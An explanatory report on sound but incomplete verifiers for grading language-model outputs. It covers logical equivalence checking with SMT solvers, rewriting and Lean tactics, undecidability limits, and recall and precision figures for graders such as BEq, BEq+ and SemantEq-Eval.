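# Sound but Incomplete Verifiers: Completeness, Speed and Their Use in Evaluating Model Outputs

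## What a sound but incomplete checker is

Language models translate theorems into formal languages, turn questions into database queries and answer mathematics problems. To measure how often the models are right, researchers grade thousands of outputs, usually with a program called a *checker* or verifier. The checker compares each output with a *reference*, which is a formula, query or answer that people already trust.

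The same claim can be written correctly in many forms. Comparing text takes the least computation, but it can fail over very small differences. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses two grading rules. For grade-school arithmetic it compares numbers, so 64 and 64.00 count as the same answer. For the competition problems of the MATH benchmark it mostly cleans up the typesetting code and compares strings, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as different answers. A better number parser would fix that case, but no parser would solve the general problem, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call the "Key Problem" in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. They explain that people can word the same content in many ways, and that the best automatic tools for recognizing when two wordings agree are the language models being evaluated.

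Formal languages only partly avoid the Key Problem. In Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs, a small trusted program called the kernel checks every proof, but only against the proof's own formal statement. As Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out in *SemantEq* (2026), the Key Problem returns when we check whether that statement matches the theorem in the textbook. One informal theorem has many correct formalizations, which differ in variable names, in the order of the hypotheses or in the library definitions they use.

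*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many correct answers text comparison rejects. Models answered questions about cause and effect with short probability formulas, which were graded both by exact match with the reference and by a checker that searches for a derivation linking the two formulas. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.58 by exact match and 0.94 by derivation. Each extra acceptance rests on a derivation, so about 36 of every 100 outputs were correct but written differently from the reference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already wrote its formulas much as the reference did, rose only from 0.88 to 0.90. It therefore scored 30 points above Mistral by exact match but four points below it by derivation.

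### Sound, complete, and the four outcomes

A checker judges whether an output has a stated relation to the reference, usually logical equivalence. It is *sound* if every output it accepts has that relation, and *complete* if it accepts every output that does. A *false acceptance* is an incorrect output that the checker accepts, and a *false rejection* is a correct output that it does not accept. The counts in the table come from a checker that Li and colleagues built and ran on 1,303 pairs of Lean statements, after reviewing the benchmark's labels.

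| | Output is correct | Output is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | true acceptance: 242 | false acceptance: 0 |
| Checker does not accept | false rejection: 127 | true rejection: 934 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 242 of 242. *Recall* is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, here 242 of 369, or 65.6%. A sound checker has a precision of 1 on any test set where it accepts something, and a complete checker has a recall of 1. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), a survey of mathematical methods for verifying software, relates the terms in the same way. However, a precision or recall of 1 on a test set does not prove that a checker is sound or complete. The zero in the table is evidence about only 1,303 pairs, and a guarantee for every pair anyone could submit has to come from the way the checker works.

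Soundness alone is also easy to achieve. A checker that accepts nothing is sound, and so is exact text comparison, as He and colleagues note, since two identical formulas mean the same thing. The useful measure of a sound checker is its recall, which is hard to measure because someone has to decide which of the rejected outputs were correct. The same 242 acceptances give a recall of 51.4% under the benchmark's original labels.

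Running a computer program can sometimes replace labelling it. Losavio, Paganoni and Furia (2025), in *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics*, took this approach with Boogie, a tool that tries to prove that the assertions in a program can never fail. They generated three million random programs, of which about 331,000 were correct in the sense that Boogie checks. Boogie accepted 80% of these, rejected about 20% and timed out on 15 programs. It accepted none of the 667,408 programs that failed when run. Some of the rejections look obviously wrong to a human reader, such as one where Boogie flagged an assertion inside a loop that never runs.

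This is how a sound but incomplete checker behaves, though the zero does not rule out soundness bugs. Boogie relies on a solver, and Losavio and colleagues point out that solvers sometimes have such bugs, which random programs are unlikely to trigger.

A "refused" output may be one that the checker has proved different from the reference, or one for which it has run out of things to try. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its checker three verdicts: certified equivalent, certified inequivalent, and *inconclusive* when it has neither proof. Many checkers cannot certify inequivalence. *ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark of translation between proof assistants, found no equivalence proof for 148 of 322 translations that Lean had accepted as well-formed. It classes these as "not established equivalent" because its list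 of proof methods is incomplete. In the table, an inconclusive verdict belongs in the bottom row, whatever score a benchmark gives it.

### Proving equivalence by refuting a difference

Take a rule about computer accounts as the reference: every administrator account has a password. Write P(x) for "x is an administrator account" and Q(x) for "x has a password". The reference is then "for all x, P(x) implies Q(x)", in symbols

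∀x (P(x) → Q(x)).

A model produces "there is no x with P(x) and not Q(x)", that is, no administrator account lacks a password:

¬∃x (P(x) ∧ ¬Q(x)).

The two strings share little beyond the letters. A checker can show that they agree in every possible collection of accounts by looking for a collection in which they disagree and proving that none exists. If R is the reference and O is the output, then ¬(R ↔ O), the negation of the biconditional "R if and only if O", is true exactly where they disagree.

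The negated biconditional could be satisfied in two ways. First, suppose R holds and O fails. Since O fails, some administrator account a has no password, but R implies that a has one. Now suppose R fails and O holds. Since R fails, some administrator account b has no password, but O rules out any such account. Both cases are contradictory, so nothing satisfies the negated biconditional and the formulas are equivalent.

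An SMT solver can do this search automatically. It takes logical constraints over numbers, strings and similar data and returns "sat" (something meets them), "unsat" (nothing does) or "unknown". *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses the SMT solver Z3 this way to check translations of English sentences into logic. An "unsat" result on the negated biconditional certifies that the translation matches that reading of the sentence. A "sat" result comes with a countermodel, a situation in which the two formulas differ. If the model had written the converse, "every account with a password is an administrator account", the solver could return a single ordinary account with a password, where the reference is true and the output false. If Z3 returns "unknown" or exceeds the time limit (three seconds by default), *FOL-Proof* counts the comparison as inconclusive. A program can always reach an answer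 for formulas as simple as the account rule, but once formulas include relations between objects, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right answer on every pair in finite time.

### A checker with three rules

Other checkers never look for a countermodel. They start from the reference, rewrite it step by step with rules that preserve meaning, and accept if they arrive at the output. A toy version needs only three rules, each usable in both directions:

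- "A → B" may become "¬(A ∧ ¬B)".
- "∀x ¬A" may become "¬∃x A".
- "A ∧ B" may become "B ∧ A".

The first rule turns the reference into ∀x ¬(P(x) ∧ ¬Q(x)). The second turns that into ¬∃x (P(x) ∧ ¬Q(x)), which is the model's output, so the checker accepts after two steps. We know the checker is sound without running an experiment, because each rule replaces an expression with an equivalent one, so a chain of any length ends at an expression equivalent to the first.

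Suppose the model instead writes the contrapositive, ∀x (¬Q(x) → ¬P(x)), which says that no account without a password is an administrator account. This is also equivalent to the reference, but the three rules can reach only five formulas from the reference, counting the reference itself, and the contrapositive is not one of them. The checker can try all five without finding a match, but this doesn't show that the output is wrong, so the checker should return "inconclusive".

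The checker lacks a rule that lets "A" become "¬¬A". With that rule, it can reach the contrapositive in four steps by rewriting the implication, swapping the two halves, putting a double negation on P(x), and turning the result back into an implication. But the rule can add negations forever, so the five reachable formulas become infinitely many and the search needs a limit. If the limit is three steps, the checker still misses the contrapositive because the search stops too early, even though it now has the rule it needs.

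He and colleagues' checker for causal formulas works the same way, using rules from probability theory and the calculus of interventions, with a limit of 20 steps. In their language, a fixed set of variables yields only finitely many formulas, so they can prove that the search would be complete without the limit. Richer languages lack this guarantee, so their checkers have to trade completeness against speed. He and colleagues argue that this trade is often acceptable for evaluation, since even an incomplete checker accepts correct answers that text comparison rejects. That advantage over text comparison is hard to dispute, but it is still unclear whether the checker misses correct answers at the same rate for every model under test.

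Misses like the toy checker's occur in practice. In an example from *Fyan* (2026), a system for formalizing whole documents, the reference defined an average by plain division, which in Lean returns zero when the divisor is zero. The candidate used a separate branch to return zero for an empty family. A separate Lean proof shows that the two definitions agree by treating the empty and non-empty families as two cases. The grader did not certify the pair because its fixed list of proof methods contained no such case split. Even renaming a separately declared structure in an otherwise identical copy of the reference can produce the verdict "not proven".

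Whether a refusal counts as a miss depends on the relation being checked, though. Yu and colleagues require a theorem's assumptions to stay assumptions and its conclusion to stay a conclusion. Contraposition alone does not meet that criterion, so a checker that refuses the contrapositive has not made a mistake.

### Testing as the mirror image

A checker can try examples instead of proving equivalence. It evaluates the reference and the output on some collections of accounts, or runs two queries on some databases, and rejects the output as soon as the results differ. Equivalent outputs always give the same results as the reference, so testing produces no false rejections. But it can accept a wrong output if none of the examples distinguishes it from the reference.

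Suppose the model writes "if there is any administrator account, then every account has a password". This is much stronger than the reference formula, yet the two agree on all four possible one-account systems, because an administrator account in such a system is the only account. With two accounts there are sixteen possible systems, and the formulas differ in the two where one account is an administrator account with a password and the other is a non-administrator account without one. A randomly chosen two-account system therefore has a one in eight chance of exposing the error.

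Because a sound prover never accepts an incorrect output and a tester never rejects a correct one, the number of correct outputs in a set lies between the number the prover accepts and the number the tester accepts. The tester's guarantee holds only when programs and queries are deterministic. A query that sorts rows by a column with ties and keeps the first ten may return different rows from the same table, so a test could reject a correct output.

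### Conflicting uses of "complete"

*Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents what database researchers call a complete verifier. It searches for tables, up to a fixed size, on which two queries give different results. Any such tables are a counterexample, which proves that the queries are not equivalent. If the verifier finds none, it reports the queries as equivalent, but that result holds only for tables up to the fixed size.

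To the letter this agrees with the definition above. A checker that refuses only on a counterexample accepts every equivalent pair, provided the solver finishes. The danger lies in how the phrase sounds, because a reader who takes "complete verifier" for the stronger tool will take its acceptances for proofs. The queries "select a from r" and "select distinct a from r" differ only in that the second drops duplicate rows, so a search limited to tables of one row finds them equivalent. Two identical rows tell them apart. (Ding and colleagues put their bound on the number of distinct rows, and so catch this pair at a bound of one.)

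The two readings of "incomplete" differ on timeouts. A checker that runs out of time on an equivalent pair has not wrongly rejected the pair, but it has not accepted it either. Clark and Katz therefore describe an inconclusive check as an abstention rather than a false rejection. Such a timeout still counts as a miss when measuring recall.

Research on finding bugs reverses the meanings of "sound" and "complete". *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) defines a bug finder as sound if all its reports are valid and complete if it eventually reports any given bug. Soundness here means raising no false alarms, whereas for a program verifier it means missing no bugs. "False positive" also has opposite meanings. In *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018), it means a spurious warning about a program, which amounts to a false rejection.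 Where the positive verdict is "equivalent", as in Li and colleagues' counts, it means a wrong output that the checker accepted.

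## Why no checker can settle every case, and what settling costs

Adding a double-negation rule let the toy checker reach the contrapositive, but it also made the search endless. More rules and a higher limit would remove further misses, but no design can remove them all for first-order logic, the language of "for all", "there is" and relations between objects.

### From equivalence to validity

A *structure* is a non-empty collection of objects, such as accounts, together with a choice of which relations hold among them. A formula is *valid* if it is true in every structure. A formula A is therefore valid exactly when it is equivalent to a fixed valid formula, such as ∀x (P(x) ∨ ¬P(x)).

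No equivalence checker for first-order logic can be sound, complete and certain to finish. Such a checker could decide whether any formula A is valid by checking whether A is equivalent to "true". David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method for deciding validity in 1928, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that there is none.

Turing's argument translates any program M into a formula φ(M) meaning "if a run starts like this and every step follows these rules, then the run halts". If M halts after fifty steps, every structure that obeys the rules contains those fifty steps, so φ(M) is valid. If M runs forever, its endless run is a structure in which the rules hold and the conclusion fails, so φ(M) is not valid. A program that could decide validity could therefore decide which programs halt, and Turing showed that no program can do that.

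The same idea can be used to construct, for any given checker, a correct pair that it fails to accept. Let C be a sound checker that always finishes. Let D be a program that builds the formula φ(D), which is valid exactly when D halts, and submits the pair φ(D) and "true" to C. This is not circular, because a program can contain a description of its own text. If C accepts the pair, D loops forever, and otherwise D halts. C cannot accept the pair, because soundness would then make φ(D) valid and D would halt, but D loops forever whenever C accepts. So C does not accept, D halts, and φ(D) is equivalent to "true". Anyone with C's source code could write this pair down. Adding it to C as a special case gives a new checker, for which the same construction produces another missed pair.

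### Which verdict a patient search can reach

A checker for first-order logic can be both sound and complete if it has no time limit, but it will run forever on some pairs that differ. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid first-order formula has a finite proof from a standard set of rules, a result known as the completeness theorem. A program can list all proofs in order of length, so if the reference R and the output O are equivalent, it eventually finds a proof of R ↔ O. Logicians call such a program a *semi-decision procedure*, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) applies the term to resolution, a classic method of automatic theorem proving.

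No similar procedure can list all non-equivalent pairs. If one program could list all equivalent pairs and another all non-equivalent pairs, we could run them side by side and wait for our pair to appear on one of the lists. It would always appear eventually, so equivalence would be decidable, which it is not.

A large collaboration in algebra has shown the imbalance in practice. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the collaboration compared 4,694 simple laws about a single operation, such as x∘y = y∘x. For each ordered pair of laws, it asked whether the first implies the second, which made 22,028,942 questions. *Case Study* (Janota, Rawson and Schulz, 2026) reports that Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, proved every one of these implications that holds. It left fewer than 1,000 questions open, all of them about implications that fail.

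Over finite structures the imbalance reverses, and a program can always find a difference between two formulas if there is one but can't always confirm that they are equivalent. To find a difference, the program goes through all structures with one object, then all with two, and so on. There are finitely many structures of each size, and testing a formula on one of them takes finite time. Confirming equivalence is harder because, as Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, no program can decide whether a formula is true in some finite structure. *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (Kirst and Larchey-Wendling, 2021) outlines the usual proof, which turns a program into a formula whose finite models match the program's terminating runs. That formula is equivalent to "false" over finite structures exactly when the program never halts. A complete set of proof rules for finite structures would therefore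 let us confirm that a program runs forever whenever it does, which is impossible. A single relation between two objects is enough to make the problem undecidable, but a language with only one-place properties, such as "is an administrator account", stays decidable.

Bolan and colleagues encountered this reversed situation when they repeated their questions for finite structures only. They settled every implication except one and its mirror image. They conjecture that this implication fails, meaning that some finite structure satisfies the first law but not the second. If they are right, an exhaustive search would eventually find such a structure, but nobody knows how large it would be or how long the search would take.

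### A difference that no finite example shows

The two kinds of search can both run forever on the same short formula. Read R(x, y) as "x ranks below y", and let H be the claim that nobody ranks below themselves, that ranking is transitive, and that everyone ranks below someone:

∀x ¬R(x,x) ∧ ∀x∀y∀z (R(x,y) ∧ R(y,z) → R(x,z)) ∧ ∀x∃y R(x,y).

Suppose the reference is H and a model outputs a contradictory formula. The output is wrong, because H is true of the natural numbers when R means "less than". But H is false in every finite structure. If we start from any object in a structure with n objects and keep moving to one that ranks above it, the first n + 1 objects we visit must include a repeat. Transitivity then puts the repeated object below itself, which H rules out.

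A prover that tries to show H equivalent to "false" assumes H and looks for a contradiction. It takes an object a, introduces an object above a, then another above that, and derives all the comparisons between them. These facts are all true of the natural numbers, so no contradiction ever appears, and the prover can keep introducing objects forever. The search through finite structures also fails, because no finite structure satisfies H. With five objects there are 2^25 ways to choose R, about 34 million, and with six there are 2^36, about 69 billion. Good tools skip most of these, but they still find nothing at any size. A checker that runs both searches under a time limit will report the pair as inconclusive, although a person can see the difference in a minute.

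In *Experiments on Infinite Model Finding in SMT Solving*, Parsert, Brown and colleagues tried this formula on the SMT solvers Z3 and cvc5, a function-synthesis tool, and their own search method, and all four failed. Their own method considered only functions and relations that depend on a single argument, which rules out "less than". When they specified that the objects were the integers and R was "greater than", the synthesis tool found the missing function, x + 1.

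A program can sometimes avoid such failures by also searching for finite descriptions of infinite structures. *An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* (Elad, Padon and Shoham, 2023) lets one node of a diagram stand for infinitely many objects, numbered by integers, and describes the relations among them with formulas about integer addition and order. For H, one node is enough, with R(i, j) read as i < j. Checking that H holds in this structure is then a question about integer arithmetic that solvers can answer. The paper's tool found infinite structures for all 21 test problems, on which Z3, cvc5 and Vampire kept running or returned "unknown". Some of the problems came from practical verification work. In a formal description of Paxos, a protocol by which computers agree on a value, the structure that made the attempted proof fail contained an infinite chain of voting rounds, which no real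 system could have.

Janota and colleagues use a different method, *saturation*, in which a prover adds consequences of its assumptions until nothing new follows. If the prover is guaranteed to find any contradiction that exists, and it stops without finding one, the assumptions are consistent and so some structure satisfies them. For the algebraic laws, Janota and colleagues show how to build that structure from the prover's final set of equations. Its objects are expressions, and two expressions count as the same object if the equations rewrite them to the same form. Saturation was the only method that refuted 304 of the implications, and 196 of these have no finite counterexample. Independent tools certified the rewriting systems used for 261 of the 304.

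*Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) extends this kind of work to laws with five operations, adding 28 classifications of laws whose only finite models are trivial. Each new method moves some pairs from "inconclusive" to "different". But no collection of methods that a program can run will identify every pair that differs, because the program could then list all those pairs, and no program can do that.

### Languages in which a checker can always finish

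All this concerns full first-order logic, but many outputs belong to simpler languages. In propositional logic, where formulas combine whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", a truth table settles every pair of formulas. A table for n statements has 2^n rows, which is more than a billion for n = 30. Stephen Cook's 1971 work implies that the problem is coNP-complete, so a fast method for all inputs would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

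The account rule from the previous section is only slightly harder. An account either is or is not an administrator account, and either has a password or does not, so it has one of four profiles. The truth of any formula built from these two properties depends only on which profiles occur. Four profiles have fifteen non-empty combinations, so a checker can settle any such pair by testing fifteen small systems. *The Classical Decision Problem*, a lecture from the Technical University of Munich, states the general result that a satisfiable formula with k one-place properties has a model with at most 2^k objects. With five properties, there are 32 profiles and more than four billion combinations.

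Two regular expressions, which are patterns for strings, are equivalent if they match the same strings. For example, (a|b)\* and (a\*b\*)\* both match every string of a's and b's. To test equivalence, a checker can turn each pattern into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the string letter by letter, and compare the two machines, but the conversion may produce exponentially many states. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in 1973 that testing equivalence is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input. They had shown in 1972 that allowing one extra abbreviation, r² for "r twice in a row", makes the memory requirement exponential. Many programming languages also allow back-references, which force a later part of the string to repeat an earlier part. Dominik Freydenberger proved in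 2013 that equivalence is undecidable for patterns with back-references.

Engineers write requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer" in linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that deciding whether any sequence of events satisfies a given formula in this logic is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether two requirements are equivalent is also PSPACE-complete. Because the logic has negation, a single formula can express that exactly one of the two requirements holds, and they are equivalent if no sequence of events satisfies that formula.

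Presburger arithmetic consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition, order and quantifiers, but not multiplication of two variables. Mojżesz Presburger gave a method for deciding them in 1929. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that every such method needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, where c is a fixed constant. When cn is 10, this lower bound has 309 digits. If variables can be multiplied together, the problem becomes undecidable.

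In databases, equivalence can always be decided for conjunctive queries, which join tables and require several conditions to hold together. For example, suppose one query on a table of friendships lists every x who has a friend y, and another lists every x who has a friend y and a friend z. Both return the same people, because y and z may be the same person. Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved in 1977 that two conjunctive queries are equivalent exactly when the variables of each can be mapped to those of the other so that every condition becomes a condition of the other query and the answer columns still match. In the example, the second query's y and z both map to the first query's y. Finding such mappings is NP-complete, but checking them once found is quick.

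That theorem treats a result as a set, without duplicates. SQL normally keeps duplicates, so a person with three friends appears three times in the first result and nine times in the second. Surajit Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi showed in 1993 that, if duplicates count, two conjunctive queries are equivalent only if they differ at most in their variable names and the order of their conditions.

All these time and memory requirements are for the hardest inputs of a given length. A short query or a formula with six letters may take milliseconds, so a PSPACE-complete problem can still be a good basis for a grader.

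### Languages in which it cannot

Further up, no checker can always finish with the right answer, but languages differ in which verdict an unlimited search can reach.

| Pairs to compare | Can a search confirm every equivalence? | Can a search confirm every difference? |
|---|---|---|
| First-order formulas, all structures | yes | no |
| First-order formulas, finite structures | no | yes |
| SQL queries with deterministic results | no | yes |
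| Real expressions with sine, exponential and absolute value | no | yes |
| Programs that may run forever | no | no |

SQL adds negation, among other things, to conjunctive queries, so a query can return its rows if a given first-order sentence holds in the database and nothing otherwise. Query equivalence is therefore undecidable, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, and Ding and colleagues conclude that no SQL verifier can be both sound and complete. This holds however long the verifier may run, whereas the corresponding claim for first-order logic over all structures requires a limit on time. If a sound checker eventually accepted every equivalent pair of queries, running it alongside a search for databases on which the queries differ would decide equivalence. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) cites undecidability as the reason for comparing queries only on databases up to a chosen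 size.

A theorem that Daniel Richardson published in 1968 limits what a checker of mathematical answers can do. It covers expressions in one real variable x, built from the rational numbers, π and ln 2 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and the functions sine, exponential and absolute value. No program can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all x. Polynomials are easy to check by expanding them and comparing coefficients. Sine matters because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer, so an expression about real numbers can encode an equation about whole numbers, and such equations can describe computations.

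A program can still confirm any difference between two of Richardson's expressions. Both are continuous, so if they differ anywhere, they differ at some fraction, and calculating both there with enough precision shows the difference. Therefore, no list of algebraic simplification rules can prove every true identity in this class. This doesn't prevent a program from recognizing that sin²x + cos²x equals 1, or from grading the answers to a typical school exam.

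Programs are the worst case for a checker. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs compute the same function as a reference program and others don't, so checking for equivalence is undecidable even when the reference is fixed.

Suppose the reference program answers 0 to every input, and let M be any program. A model could output a program that ignores its input, runs M to the end and then answers 0. This program is equivalent to the reference exactly when M halts, so a checker that confirmed every difference would also confirm every case where M runs forever, which no procedure can do. A model could also output a program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and answers 1 if M has halted by then and 0 if not. This program is equivalent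 to the reference exactly when M never halts, so no checker can confirm every equivalence either. The second program always finishes, so restricting a benchmark to programs that terminate would not make equivalence provable in every case.

Lean is at least as expressive as all of these, but it adds a different kind of gap, because some statements can be neither proved nor disproved in it. A program can list every Lean proof and so find every equivalence that follows from Lean's axioms. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system this strong whose axioms a program can list has such undecidable statements. One in Lean is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. If a model's output were the continuum hypothesis and the reference were "true", Lean could prove neither that they are equivalent nor that they differ.

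### Deciding satisfiability is not deciding equivalence

When logicians call a class of formulas decidable, they usually mean that a program can tell which of its formulas are satisfiable, but a checker needs more than that. The clearest example is the exists-forall class, whose formulas have any number of "there is" quantifiers followed by any number of "for all" quantifiers, and contain no function symbols.

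Satisfiability is decidable for this class of formulas. If ∃x∃y∀z F is true in some structure, it stays true when we delete every object except those that serve as x and y, because "for all z" then covers fewer objects. So if a formula with m leading "there is" quantifiers is true in some structure, it is true in one with at most m objects (or one object, if m is zero). A program can try all structures up to that size and so decide whether the formula is equivalent to "false".

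No method can decide, for every exists-forall formula, whether it is equivalent to "true". A formula is equivalent to "true" (valid) if its negation is unsatisfiable, and negating an exists-forall formula gives a forall-exists formula. János Surányi proved in 1959 that satisfiability is undecidable for formulas of the form ∀x∀y∀z∃w. The ranking formula H has this form once we move its quantifiers to the front, so its negation, ¬H, is an exists-forall formula. A program can tell at once that ¬H is not equivalent to "false", because a single object that ranks below itself satisfies it. Z3 and cvc5 got stuck on whether ¬H is equivalent to "true", though other methods can settle that.

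The general reason is that the formula a checker sends to its solver, ¬(R ↔ O), contains both the reference R and its negation. Negating a propositional or temporal formula gives another formula in the same logic, but negating an exists-forall formula usually gives one outside the exists-forall class. Equivalence is still decidable for some smaller classes, such as formulas with only "for all" quantifiers and no function symbols, because "R holds and O fails" is then an exists-forall formula. Both the account rule and "no account outranks itself" have this restricted form.

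Even experts can misjudge whether a class of formulas is decidable. In the 1930s Gödel proved that satisfiability is decidable for formulas that begin with two "for all" quantifiers followed by "there is" quantifiers, and he remarked that the same method works if the formulas may also use the equals sign. When Burton Dreben asked him for details in 1966, Gödel replied that he remembered no difficulty. Goldfarb (1984) proved in *The Unsolvability of the Gödel Class with Identity* that Gödel was wrong, because adding the equals sign makes the class undecidable, even with a single "there is". Logicians have since completed a classification by quantifier order, symbols and use of equality, which *The Decision Problem for Regular First-Order Theories* (2024) describes. In it, 16 undecidable and 6 decidable classes determine the status of all the rest.

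### How often the hard cases occur

If a language is undecidable, a sound checker that always finishes must miss infinitely many correct pairs. If it missed only finitely many, its builders could add those pairs as a list and get a checker that decides the language, which is impossible. But an infinite set can still be a tiny share of the whole. For example, there are infinitely many square numbers, but only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are square.

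*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) defines this idea precisely for sets of whole numbers. Such a set is "almost decidable" if a program can decide membership on some decidable collection of inputs whose share of all inputs up to N tends to 1 as N grows. Some undecidable sets are almost decidable and others are not. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that even the halting problem can be almost decidable in a related sense, because a fast program gives the right answer for nearly all Turing machines with many states. This result depends on using machines whose tape has a left end, since a machine with randomly chosen instructions very probably runs off that end before doing anything complicated. Programmers don't choose instructions at random, so the theorem gives little reason for optimism about real code.

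The algebraic laws are a better test because they include every law up to a certain size, and nobody selected them for being easy. Whether one law implies another is undecidable in general, yet Vampire alone left fewer than one question in 22,000 open, and Bolan and colleagues settled every question over unrestricted structures. The last questions took a lot of work, and the hardest required several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. But short laws about one operation are not a sample of what language models write when they translate a theorem or a question about a database.

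The pair that the argument from Turing guarantees, φ(D) and "true", is an even less likely output, because it encodes the source code of the checker that will grade it. An ordinary miss may have nothing to do with undecidability. For example, the toy checker failed to connect the account rule with its contrapositive, although checking fifteen small systems would have settled that pair.

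## Proof search under a time limit

A program that searches for a Lean proof of equivalence could run forever when the output is wrong, so it needs a rule for when to stop. That rule and the proof steps the program may try determine which correct outputs it misses.

*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with the theorem that any finite group with an even number of elements has an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. One formalization assumes that the number of elements is "even", while the other assumes that dividing it by 2 leaves remainder 0.

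To derive the second statement from the first, the checker writes a Lean file containing the first statement as a theorem, with the placeholder "sorry" instead of a proof. Lean lets later proofs use such a theorem. The checker then adds the second statement below it, which needs a real proof. Two steps are enough here. A number with remainder 0 is even, and the first theorem then supplies the required element. If Lean accepts this proof, the first statement implies the second. The checker then swaps the statements and repeats the process, accepting the pair only if both attempts succeed.

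Both directions matter because a wrong formalization is often a weaker or stronger version of the right one. Liu and colleagues had experts label 200 model-written formalizations, of which 70 were correct. A simple library search in one direction accepted 48 of the correct ones, but also 16 wrong ones. Requiring both directions removed all 16 wrong ones and only one correct one.

### BEq: library search, then a language model

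Lean has a built-in test of whether two expressions are the same, called *definitional equality*. It renames variables, unfolds definitions and computes. The test is fast but very strict. For a natural number n, it treats n + 0 as the same as n, but not 0 + n, because of how the library defines addition. It recognized only eight of the 70 correct formalizations.

Liu and colleagues' checker, BEq, extends this test with *tactics*, the commands that make up Lean proofs. In each direction, it first runs the tactic "exact?", which searches the library and the current assumptions for a fact that proves the goal. If that fails, a language model with 20 billion parameters writes several short proofs, using only eleven tactics. Lean runs each proof, and the direction succeeds if at least one works and uses the other statement.

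BEq accepted 51 of the 70 correct formalizations and none of the 130 wrong ones, for a recall of 72.9% and a precision of 100%. The language model contributed little, since library search alone accepted 47. Adding the model raised the total to 50 with one attempt, and it stayed at 50 with eight attempts and reached 51 with sixteen. Liu and colleagues also tried permitting 17 further tactics, some of them much more powerful. With sixteen attempts, recall did not change, and BEq accepted a wrong formalization in one of the two sampling modes.

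### BEq_L and BEq+: a fixed list of tactics

*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) removed the language model from the checker in order to score up to 1,000 formalizations of each problem. The remaining checker runs on an ordinary processor. *ITPEval* made the same change because a second model inside the grader would add its own random variation to the scores.

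Poiroux and colleagues' simpler checker, BEq_L, uses only the "exact?" tactic, and its proof of one statement has to use the other. Without this condition, the tactic could prove the goal from the library alone, and two unrelated theorems would count as equivalent.

Their stronger checker, BEq+, goes through a fixed list of strategies in each direction:

1. Run BEq_L.
2. Match the conclusions. If the other statement's conclusion fits the goal, apply it. If it fits only partly, turn the differences into new goals. Then try to close whatever is left with four automatic tactics, which handle propositional logic, simplification with linear arithmetic, identities in rings, and library search.
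3. Prove the other statement's conclusion as an intermediate fact, and try to get from there to the goal by simplification and library search.

The group theorem illustrates the second strategy. Applying the first formalization leaves one new goal, that the number of elements is even. Library search can prove this from the assumption about the remainder. If all three strategies fail in either direction, BEq+ does not accept the pair.

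Poiroux and colleagues tested both checkers on ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 model-written formalizations labeled by humans, 1,142 of them as correct. BEq_L had 100% precision and 30.9% recall, while BEq+ had 98.0% precision and 48.3% recall. The work appeared the following year as *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2025).

The recall figures for BEq+ (48.3%) and BEq (72.9%) cannot be compared directly, because they come from different test sets. Library search alone had a recall of 30.9% on the BEq+ test set and 67.1% on the BEq test set. Poiroux and colleagues think BEq+ is very likely the better checker, because it improved on library search by more than half, while BEq's language model improved on it by less than a tenth. This comparison overstates the advantage of BEq+, which had more room to improve. Of the pairs that library search missed,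 BEq+ recovered about 25% and the language model 17%, which still favours BEq+, but by much less.

Recall also depends heavily on how long the statements are. Poiroux and colleagues split the data into three groups of about 1,250 pairs each:

| Length of the reference | Recall of BEq_L | Recall of BEq+ |
|---|---|---|
| under 115 characters | 39.9% | 62.5% |
| 115 to 165 characters | 28.2% | 41.0% |
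| over 165 characters | 17.2% | 29.6% |

Longer statements may be harder because they contain more clauses, and a checker has to match all of them to accept a pair. If it matched each clause with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it would accept 73% of statements with three clauses but only 35% of those with ten.

### SemantEq-Eval: five stages from cheap to costly

SemantEq-Eval, which produced the counts in this report's first table, handles the common differences between formalizations before it uses the library. Li and colleagues found that most correct formalizations differ from the reference in presentation, such as the order of the conditions. If two statements are identical apart from variable names and unfolded definitions, SemantEq-Eval accepts them immediately. Otherwise it tries to prove each statement from the other. It runs up to five stages in each direction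 and stops at the first proof that passes its audits, which test whether the proof really uses the other statement.

The first stage applies the other statement directly to the goal. The second rewrites both statements into a standard form, using a fixed set of logical identities and rules for converting between types of number, and tries again. The third splits both statements at words such as "and", "or" and "there is", and matches the pieces. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the reference requires a set V that is open, contains x, has a compact closure, and has its closure inside another set U. The candidate lists the same four conditions in a different order, so rearranging them is enough, without any theorem about open or compact sets.

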